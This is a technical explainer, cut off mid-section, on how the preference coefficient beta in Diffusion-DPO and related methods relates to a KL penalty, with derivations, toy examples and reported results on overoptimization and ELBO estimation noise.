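# Beta as an implicit KL constraint in Diffusion-DPO, D3PO and related preference methods

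## Diffusion models, preference pairs and the KL-regularized objective

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture of what a written prompt describes. Developers first train it on captioned images. Many then adjust it to human taste with preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt, one that a person preferred (the winner) and one they passed over (the loser). Diffusion-DPO and D3PO are methods for this second stage that adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. According to Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models.

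The loss in both Diffusion-DPO and D3PO contains a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, and a coefficient called beta. The usual view is that these two keep the trained model close to the original, even though neither method computes a penalty during training for moving away from it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this constraint in the language-model version of DPO as "implicitly integrated through the use of the reference model". Judging that view requires knowing how a diffusion model assigns probability to an image and which optimization problem the DPO loss comes from.

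### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process is a fixed procedure for destroying an image. It starts from a clean image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps until almost nothing but noise remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used $T = 1{,}000$. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so one can jump straight to any step $t$:

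$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives at step $t$. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

The reverse process, which is learned, starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeatedly draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$, where $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The network takes in $x_t$, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$ that went into $x_t$. A fixed formula converts that prediction into the mean of the Gaussian. Training adds noise to an image at a randomly chosen step and adjusts the weights to reduce the denoising error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$, the squared difference between the added noise and the predicted noise. Even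 a perfect network would not bring this error to zero. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a noisy image does not determine the clean one behind it, so the best available prediction is an average over the possibilities.

### Why the likelihood of an image is expensive

DPO needs the probability that a model gives to a particular output. For a language model this is cheap, because the probability of a sentence is a product of token probabilities that the network computes anyway. A diffusion model can reach the same $x_0$ along endlessly many noisy paths, and the probability of $x_0$ is an integral over all of them:

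$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int\!\cdots\!\int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T\mid c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T.$$

Another route treats generation as a differential equation and tracks how the equation stretches or squeezes volume along the way. This gives an exact likelihood in principle, but it requires a divergence term that is computationally demanding. For an image made of $D$ numbers, *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the term takes computation of order $D^2$ to evaluate exactly and order $D$ to estimate noisily, and a solver needs it repeatedly along the path. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single likelihood takes hundreds to thousands of network evaluations. The paper's own method cuts this by two orders of magnitude but requires an extra trained component. A preference method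 would need such likelihoods for both images of every pair, and gradients through them.

The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood of an image. Its derivation uses the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over samples from the first; it is zero only if the two are the same. At each step, Ho and colleagues compare the model's reverse Gaussian with the Gaussian that describes the same step when the clean image is known. With fixed variances, the KL divergence between two Gaussians depends only on the squared distance between their means, and under noise prediction that distance becomes a denoising error. Up to a constant, and some special treatment of the last step, the result is

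$$-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c) \;\le\; \sum_{t} \lambda_t\, \mathbb E_\epsilon \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 + \text{const}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\left(\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^{2},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the one-step counterpart of $\bar\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the reverse step. (Diffusion papers write $\beta_t$ for $1-\alpha_t$. It is unrelated to the preference coefficient beta.) An image therefore has a high ELBO when the network is good at removing noise from it.

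The weights $\lambda_t$ vary widely. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, and $\sigma_t^2$ set to the variance of the added noise, $\lambda_t$ is about 0.27 at step 2 and 0.01 at step 1,000. Yet Ho and colleagues got their best pictures by setting every weight to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this improved FID (a measure of realism, lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17, while the likelihood bound got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) partly reconciles these results by showing that typical reweighted losses are still variational bounds, up to a constant shift. But Ho and colleagues also found that most of the information in their likelihoods describes details too fine to see. Any constraint stated in terms of likelihood should therefore be treated with caution, since closeness in likelihood doesn't guarantee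 closeness in appearance, or vice versa.

### Rewards, preferences and the price of moving away

A preference pair records a choice and no score. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that each image has a hidden reward $r(c,x)$ for prompt $c$, and that the chance of a person preferring one image to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

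Two images with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 gives the higher-reward image a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every image for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, uses this model to fit an explicit reward function to the pairs. It then looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence to the reference:

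$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb E_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\,[\,r(c,x)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

The objective subtracts beta units of reward for each unit of KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the outputs that people judged, and because the model can otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

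The problem has an exact solution, the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalized:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big).$$

The normalizer $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(c) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p^*)$. Only the second term depends on $p$, and it is largest when $p = p^*$, which confirms the solution.

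A small example shows how strongly beta matters. Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on a blue sphere", only three images are possible, and the reward is too high for vivid colours.

| Image | Reward | Reference | Solution at beta = 1 | Solution at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, dull colours | 0 | 0.70 | 0.561 | 0.001 |
| B: correct, well lit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| C: vivid, sphere missing | 1 | 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.967 |
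| Expected reward | | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.983 |
| KL to the reference | | 0 | 0.052 | 2.79 |

At beta = 1 the unnormalized weights are 0.70, $0.25\,e^{0.5} = 0.412$ and $0.05\,e = 0.136$, so $Z = 1.248$. At beta = 0.1 they are 0.70, $0.25\,e^{5} = 37.1$ and $0.05\,e^{10} = 1101.3$, so $Z = 1139.1$. The identity $\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb E[r]/\beta - \log Z$ then gives a KL of $0.274 - 0.222 = 0.052$ at beta = 1 and $9.831 - 7.038 = 2.79$ at beta = 0.1.

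Image C, which ignores half the prompt, goes from one in twenty samples to nearly all of them. At beta = 0.1, the KL penalty does little to prevent this. Switching completely to C gives a KL of only $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, so the penalty is 0.30 units of reward, while the switch raises the expected reward by 0.825. The penalty depends on how rare an image is under the reference model, not on whether it follows the prompt. The solution depends on the rewards and beta only through $r/\beta$, so a value of beta is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

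### The DPO loss in four lines

Rafailov and colleagues run the solution backwards. They do not start from a reward and look for the best model. They ask which reward a given model would be optimal for, and fit that reward to the preferences:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p^*(x\mid c) &= p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)\,/\,Z(c)\\[4pt]
r(c,x) &= \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)\\[4pt]
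r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l) &= \beta\left[\log\frac{p^*(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \log\frac{p^*(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right]\\[4pt]
\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) &= -\,\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\!\big(\beta\,[\,\rho_\theta(x^w) - \rho_\theta(x^l)\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The normalizer $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt, which both images share, so the subtraction cancels it in the third line. Without this cancellation the method would be impractical, because computing $Z(c)$ requires summing over every possible output. The fourth line replaces $p^*$ with the trainable model $p_\theta$, writes each log-ratio as $\rho_\theta(x)$ for short, and inserts the difference into the Bradley-Terry model.

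Each log-ratio $\rho_\theta(x)$ in the loss is the trained model's log-probability of the image $x$ minus the reference model's. Beta times the log-ratio is the implicit reward. The term in brackets, the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, is the margin.

In the example, people prefer C to A in 73 percent of comparisons because the rewards differ by 1. At beta = 1, the loss is lowest when the margin between the log-ratios of C and A is 1. At beta = 0.1, the loss for the same preferences is lowest at a margin of 10, with a log-ratio of +2.96 for C and −7.04 for A. Beta affects DPO by setting this target margin, so a smaller beta means the model must move further to account for the same preferences.

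The match with the KL-regularized objective holds at the minimum of the loss, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds, the pairs determine the preferences, and the likelihoods are exact. It is not guaranteed for a model halfway through training on a finite dataset. For each pair, a training step moves the weights in the direction that raises $\log p_\theta(x^w\mid c)$ and lowers $\log p_\theta(x^l\mid c)$, with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot\text{margin})$. The reference model affects the step only through this strength, which fades as the margin grows. Diffusion-DPO keeps this structure but replaces the log-likelihoods with denoising errors.

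### What overoptimization looks like

Image C is a toy case of overoptimization, in which a training or proxy score rises while the quality people care about falls. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) report real cases in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, on several rewards. When the reward was HPSv2, a learned preference score, that score and the aesthetic score rose while measures of correct composition fell, and the images became over-saturated. Under every reward they tried, they also saw warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body merged with a bear's head.

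Work on diffusion and related models describes much the same look. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) adds repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns, which viewers see as texture artifacts. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) counts the loss of diversity among the most serious symptoms. All of these reports concern training against an explicit reward. An implicit reward fitted to a limited set of preference pairs can be wrong in similar ways, but experiments are needed to determine whether it produces the same symptoms.

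A common check for overoptimization is to train on one score and monitor others. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), for instance, uses the LAION aesthetic score as the reward and monitors CLIP score and ImageReward.

### Data, base models and measures

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset of preference pairs, through a web application in which users write a prompt, see two images and pick one or declare a tie. The version in their experiments has 583,747 training examples, from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users; a later release has more than a million examples. The dataset is still in use, for example in *Personalize at Test Time* (2026). Its prompts are unevenly distributed. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, calculate that 34.9 percent of Pick-a-Pic's examples have a prompt that occurs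 more than 50 times.

The relevant base models are Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), from 2022, and its larger successor Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), from 2023. Both are old by 2026 standards, but their weights are public. The Pick-a-Pic images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned SD 1.5), but not from SD 1.5 itself. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as starting from pairs sampled from the reference model. Where that is impossible, they first fine-tune the reference on the winners to narrow the gap. Training plain SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic therefore means comparing log-ratios on images that the reference might seldom produce.

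Seven measures recur in the experiments:

- PickScore is a version of CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a common space, which Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic choices.
- HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP; its training data come from a collection of 798,090 human choices.
- ImageReward scores an image against its prompt after training on 136,892 compared pairs, which annotators had rated for alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, as *ImageReward* (2023) reports.
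- The LAION aesthetic score comes from a small network on top of CLIP features that predicts how highly people would rate an image's looks, without reference to the prompt.
- CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's representation of the image and its representation of the prompt.
- GenEval uses an object detector to check whether the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt appear in the image.
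- FID compares the feature statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, and ignores prompts altogether.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are learned proxies for human preference. The aesthetic score is a learned proxy for taste, since it was trained on ratings of single images rather than choices between two. CLIP score, GenEval and FID also rely on neural networks, but those networks were not trained on preferences.

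Kirstain and colleagues tested several proxies for human preference on the Pick-a-Pic test set and report an accuracy of 70.5 percent for PickScore, against 68.0 for human annotators, 61.1 for ImageReward, 60.8 for CLIP and 56.8 for the aesthetic score, which was no better than random guessing. In a separate comparison of models on everyday captions, FID's ranking correlated at −0.900 with the human ranking. Hong and colleagues tested failures closer to those described above, using 202 pairs in which one image had visible artifacts and the other had none. Counting ties as half, ImageReward gave the clean image the higher score 68 percent of the time, HPSv2 53 percent and the aesthetic score 42 percent. Papers use the last two scores to show improvement, but both are near or below chance at detecting a deformed object.

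Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes picks the prettier image even when it matches the prompt less closely. PickScore is also trained on the same Pick-a-Pic choices as many preference methods, so a rise in PickScore after such training shows mainly that the model has fitted the preferences in that dataset. GenEval is the more independent test of prompt fidelity, or how well the image matches the prompt, though it covers only what an object detector can verify.

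## How Diffusion-DPO replaces a likelihood ratio with denoising errors

Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. They used four substitutions to turn the DPO loss, which requires the likelihood of both images under both models, into a loss that requires only four denoising errors. Beta appears in the formula at every stage, but the quantity it multiplies changes.

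### From images to denoising paths

The likelihood of a finished image is expensive to compute, but that of a single denoising path $x_{0:T}$ is just a product of Gaussians. Wallace and colleagues therefore move the whole problem to paths. They assign a reward $R(c,x_{0:T})$ to each path, define the reward of an image as the average over the paths that end in it, and measure the KL divergence between distributions of paths:

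$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb E_{x_{0:T}\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\,[R(c,x_{0:T})] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big).$$

The path KL is never smaller than the image KL. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, rely on this fact in a related method: they cannot compute the image KL, so they penalize an upper bound on it. The chain rule for KL divergences shows what the bound adds:

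$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{image}} + \mathbb E_{x_0\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\big).$$

The extra term measures how much the two models differ in the paths they take to the same image. Suppose a trained model produces every image exactly as often as the reference does. The reference reaches each image through either of two noisy intermediate images, half the time each, while the trained model uses them 90 and 10 percent of the time. The image KL is zero, but the path KL is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 = 0.37$. At beta = 1, the objective subtracts 0.37 units of reward even though the distribution of final images is unchanged.

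This extra penalty disappears at the optimum if the reward depends only on the finished image. The optimal path distribution is then $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\exp(r(c,x_0)/\beta)/Z(c)$. Summing it over all the noisy stages gives the image-level solution of the previous section, with the same beta. Beta therefore keeps the same meaning for a model that can represent any distribution over paths. A real diffusion model can't quite do this, because its steps are Gaussian and it draws its starting noise from the same distribution as the reference. The optimal path distribution would also favour starting noises that tend to lead to high-reward images.

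The next move is the same as in ordinary DPO: solve for the reward, and let the normalizer cancel between winner and loser. Up to the part that cancels, the implicit reward of an image is beta times an average over paths, and that average has a simple exact form:

$$\mathbb E_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\big).$$

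Partway through training, then, the implicit reward is at least beta times the image's log-ratio, and usually more.

Lai and colleagues give three reasons why this version can't be used directly for training. First, it averages over the model's own denoising paths that end in a given training image, and there is no practical way to sample those paths. Second, the distribution of the paths depends on the weights being trained, so gradients would have to pass through the sampling. Third, each path has hundreds or thousands of steps, which both models would have to evaluate for both images.

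### Moving the average outside the log-sigmoid

Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the probability of the starting noise cancels and the log-ratio of a path is the sum of its $T$ step-level log-ratios. (D3PO applies beta directly to these step-level ratios.) Let $\Delta_t$ be the winner's log-ratio at step $t$ minus the loser's. The sum of $\Delta_t$ over all steps is $T$ times its average, which suggests training on one random step at a time.

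The obstacle is that the average sits inside the log-sigmoid. Jensen's inequality allows it to move out, at a price. For a convex function, the average of the function is at least the function of the average, and $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big) \;\le\; \mathbb E_{t}\,\mathbb E\,\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\,T\,\Delta_t)\big].$$

Lai and colleagues apply the inequality twice, first to the average over paths and then to the average over steps, which gives an upper bound on the loss. Training on this bound limits how high the loss can be, but the weights that minimize the bound may not minimize the loss.

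The bound can be loose. Suppose $\beta T\Delta_t$ is 5 at half of the steps and −3 at the other half. The left side of the bound is the loss at the average margin of 1, which is 0.31. The right side is the average of the losses at 5 and −3, which are 0.007 and 3.05, so it equals 1.53. For margins near zero, the gap between the two sides is roughly $\beta^2/8$ times the variance of $T\Delta_t$, so a larger beta makes the bound looser.

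Beta still sets the size of the total margin. If annotators prefer the winner with probability $P$, and the model is free to choose each $\Delta_t$, the right-hand side is lowest when every $\beta T\Delta_t$ equals $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Adding up the steps gives a total margin of $\frac1\beta\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, the same target as in ordinary DPO. But the new loss also penalizes an uneven spread across steps. A model that reached this total by putting the whole preference into the few steps where the composition takes shape would minimize the original loss but not this one.

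### Forward noising in place of the model's own paths

The averages still run over the model's own paths to $x_0$. Wallace and colleagues replace these paths with samples from the forward process, $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$, which produces noisy versions of the training image with little computation. Hu and colleagues make the same replacement and describe it as an approximation for efficient training. Lai and colleagues switch to forward-noised images in their last formula without comment.

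No inequality covers this substitution. To see what it does, keep the average inside the log-sigmoid for a moment. The ELBO of an image is $\mathbb E_q[\log p(x_{0:T}\mid c) - \log q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)]$. The $q$ term is the same for both models and drops out of the difference:

$$\mathbb E_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0).$$

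The log-likelihood exceeds the ELBO by a gap, $G(x_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\Vert\,p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\big)$, which measures how far the forward-noised versions of an image are from the stages through which the model would actually have reached it. Hence

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)} = \big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big] + \big[G_\theta(x_0) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big].$$

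Each gap is at least zero, but their difference can have either sign, so bounding each likelihood does not bound the ratio.

Extending the two-stage example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the forward process takes an image to each of two noisy stages with probability 0.5. The reference model gives the image a probability of 0.20, with 0.10 through each stage. The trained model gives it 0.30, with 0.27 through one stage and 0.03 through the other.

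| Quantity for this image | Value |
|---|---|
| True log-ratio, $\log(0.30/0.20)$ | +0.41 |
| Average path log-ratio over the trained model's own paths | +0.77 |
| Average path log-ratio over the forward process (the ELBO difference) | −0.11 |

The trained model has made the image 1.5 times as likely, but the ELBO difference is negative. If the two models swap roles, the true log-ratio is −0.41 and the ELBO difference is +0.11. A loss that uses ELBOs would then treat the image as more likely than before, although it had become less likely.

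The example is deliberately exaggerated. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the gaps cancel exactly. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on diffusion language models, argues that the gap is negligible for a well-trained model with very small steps, and that the symmetric form of the DPO loss reduces the remainder. Both points are reasonable at the start of training, but "well-trained" here means trained to remove noise. The gap is zero only if the reverse process exactly undoes the noising of the model's own images, and the preference loss has no term that preserves this property. The symmetry helps only to the extent that training changes the gaps of winners and losers by the same amount, and the loss pushes winners and losers in opposite directions.

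The remaining algebra is exact. Once $x_0$ and $x_t$ are fixed, the forward process gives a Gaussian for $x_{t-1}$. The average over this Gaussian can stay inside the log-sigmoid, where it turns the step-level log-ratio into a difference of denoising errors:

$$\mathbb E_{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} = -\lambda_t\, d_t(x_0), \qquad d_t(x_0) = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2.$$

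Here $\lambda_t$ is the ELBO weight from the previous section. The number $d_t$ is positive when the trained model is worse than the reference at removing the same noise from the same image. Putting everything together gives the Diffusion-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E_{(c,x^w,x^l),\,t,\,\epsilon}\;\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\big[d_t(x^w) - d_t(x^l)\big]\Big),$$

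with $\omega_t = \lambda_t$ if one follows the derivation to the letter. The loss falls when the trained model improves on the reference more for the winner than for the loser. It also falls when the trained model gets worse on both images, provided that it gets worse faster on the loser.

With the exact weights, the average value inside the log-sigmoid is beta times the amount by which the winner's ELBO difference exceeds the loser's. By Jensen's inequality, the loss is then an upper bound on a DPO loss written with ELBOs. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the DPO loss written with likelihoods.

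The forward process is also used to estimate the KL divergence itself. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far one version of a model has moved from the pretrained one. A true KL would average over images that the moved model generates. The paper instead averages over noised winners from the training batch, and finds this good enough for monitoring. However, this estimate is a difference of denoising losses, so it can be negative, and it rises when the moved model denoises the winners less well than the pretrained one. It is useful for detecting degradation, but a model could change what it generates a good deal without raising the estimate.

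### A constant time weight

The last substitution is made more in practice than in the derivation. Kang and colleagues write that earlier work treated the weighting schedule as a constant. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) likewise write that the weight is typically constant.

Since the weight multiplies beta, using a constant weight is equivalent to using the exact weights with a beta that varies over the denoising process. Measured against the exact weights quoted in the previous section, this effective beta is about 27 times as large at the noisiest step as at step 2. The average of the number inside the log-sigmoid is then a margin in the unweighted denoising loss that gave Ho and colleagues their best images, rather than an ELBO margin. Constraining this loss is different from constraining the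 KL divergence in the original objective, though it may well be better if the aim is to preserve how images look.

Yang and colleagues also derive the loss without using paths. They start from the DPO loss for images and replace the likelihood of an image, $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, with the probability of recovering it from one noisy version, $p_\theta(x_0\mid x_t,c)$, which they treat as a Gaussian centred on the network's one-step estimate of the clean image. The log-ratio then becomes $d_t$ times a factor that depends on the step and on the variance of the Gaussian. They approximate the main part of this factor as 1, which holds if the variance equals the ratio of noise to signal at step $t$. This derivation is shorter, but no bound justifies its initial replacement either, and it does not produce the factor $T$ without further assumptions. The final formula is therefore compatible with more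 than one interpretation of what beta multiplies.

### What remains of beta times KL

| Substitution | Relation to what it replaces | What beta multiplies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Path KL for image KL | Upper bound on the penalty; same optimum for an unrestricted model and a reward on finished images | The log-ratio of whole paths |
| Average moved outside the log-sigmoid | Upper bound on the loss | $T$ times the log-ratio of one random step |
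| Forward process for the model's own paths | Approximation, with an error of either sign | A one-sample estimate of an ELBO difference |
| Constant weight for $\lambda_t$ | Approximation | An unweighted difference in denoising errors |

The parts of DPO that survive the derivation exactly are mostly structural. The normalizer cancels, and the loss compares the winner with the loser and measures each model's error relative to the other's on the same noisy image. Beta is exactly the coefficient of a KL penalty only in the path objective at the start of the derivation. Everything between that objective and the training loss is a bound or an approximation. Because an approximation follows the bounds, no chain of inequalities connects the training loss to the KL divergence between the trained model's images and the reference model's.

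The constraint depends on the log-sigmoid in the Diffusion-DPO loss. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simplified loss that drops the log-sigmoid and averages a weighted $d_t(x^w) - d_t(x^l)$. The reference model's errors don't depend on the trained weights, so they contribute nothing to the gradient of this simplified loss. Training would take the same steps whatever the reference was, and beta could only rescale them, although Lai and colleagues write that the model stays anchored to the reference. The actual Diffusion-DPO loss keeps the sigmoid factor of ordinary DPO, and any constraint beta imposes comes from how that factor shrinks the training steps.

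### One random timestep and one draw of noise

The shrinking depends on a noisy estimate of the margin. For each pair, training draws one timestep and one set of noise per image, computes the four denoising errors, and multiplies the result by $T$. With 1,000 steps, this multiplies both the signal and the random variation from the draw by 1,000.

The trained model and the reference receive the same noisy image, so much of the sampling randomness affects both errors and cancels in $d_t$. Lai and colleagues reduce this randomness further by using the same noise for the winner and the loser.

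The best measurements of this noise come from text. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden words and, like an image diffusion model, provides only an ELBO instead of a likelihood. Zhu and colleagues put ELBOs into the DPO loss for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and analysed how estimating them by sampling affects the loss. Their target is the loss with the full ELBOs inside the log-sigmoid. Even if a noisy estimate of beta times the margin is right on average, the average loss is wrong because the log-sigmoid is curved. This is the Jensen gap described earlier. Wallace and colleagues accept the one-sample loss as an upper bound and minimize it, while Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as a bias and try to reduce it.

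The bias is provably at most the average standard deviation of the estimate, and the extra variance in the loss is at most four times the average variance of the estimate (before dividing by the number of pairs in a batch). For given ELBO noise, the variance of the estimate grows with the square of beta and is inversely proportional to the number of samples. For a fixed number of samples, it is lowest when each sample has its own timestep. Sharing samples between the trained model and the reference lowers it further as long as their ELBO estimates are positively correlated, as one would expect, since the two models began as copies.

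Zhu and colleagues then trained LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs under several sampling schemes. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard is a set of demanding open-ended requests.

| Samples per ELBO | Shared with the reference | Variance of the estimate | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
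| 4, all at one timestep | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at four timesteps | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, at eight timesteps | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, at four timesteps | no | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

A variance of 44 is a standard deviation of 6.6, which is large given that an estimate of 2 already means the model ranks the pair correctly with 88 percent confidence. If the noise is roughly normal, a pair whose true value is 2 will look wrongly ranked in 38 percent of draws. The sigmoid factor that scales the pair's training step, through which beta is supposed to act, should be 0.12. Averaged over the noise it is nearly 0.4, so the average step is about three times as large as it would be under the exact loss.

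Still, the last row shows that high variance in the estimate need not lower scores much. Without sharing, that variance is about a thousand times higher than in the matching row with sharing, yet the GSM8K score drops by only 0.8 points and the Arena-Hard score is the best in the table. The variance of the gradient rises only about fourfold and stays below its value with a single shared sample. A likely reason is that the sigmoid factor lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far an extreme estimate can distort a step. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unshared samples may expose the model to more varied data. Using more samples improved results on nearly every test, but eight samples take about eight times the computation of one.

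The later and much larger *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) went back to a single sample of timestep and noise for each ELBO. Its models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters, were trained on 1.5 million preference pairs with beta at 0.1. The paper describes beta as controlling the deviation from the reference, just as for exact likelihoods. Both language projects keep the ELBO's own time weights, so they make one fewer substitution in the original objective than Diffusion-DPO usually does. These numbers don't show how noisy the estimates are for Diffusion-DPO on images, because the variance depends on beta, the weighting and the kind of data.

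### Inversion-DPO and the cost of forward noising

More samples reduce the noise but leave the ELBO gap where it was. Closing the gap requires noisy images that lie on the model's own path to $x_0$. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, try to supply them. They blame the forward process for large estimation errors and inefficient training, and replace it with DDIM inversion. DDIM is a way of sampling from a diffusion model without fresh randomness at each step, so that the starting noise determines the image. Running it backwards leads from a given image to the noise that would have produced it:

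$$x_t = \sqrt{\tfrac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \Big(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - \sqrt{\tfrac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)\,\epsilon_{\text{net}}(x_{t-1},t-1,c),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{net}}$ is the prediction of the network that does the inverting. The formula relies on the network predicting nearly the same noise at neighbouring steps, which is true only if the steps are small. Li and colleagues use 20, 40 or 80 of them.

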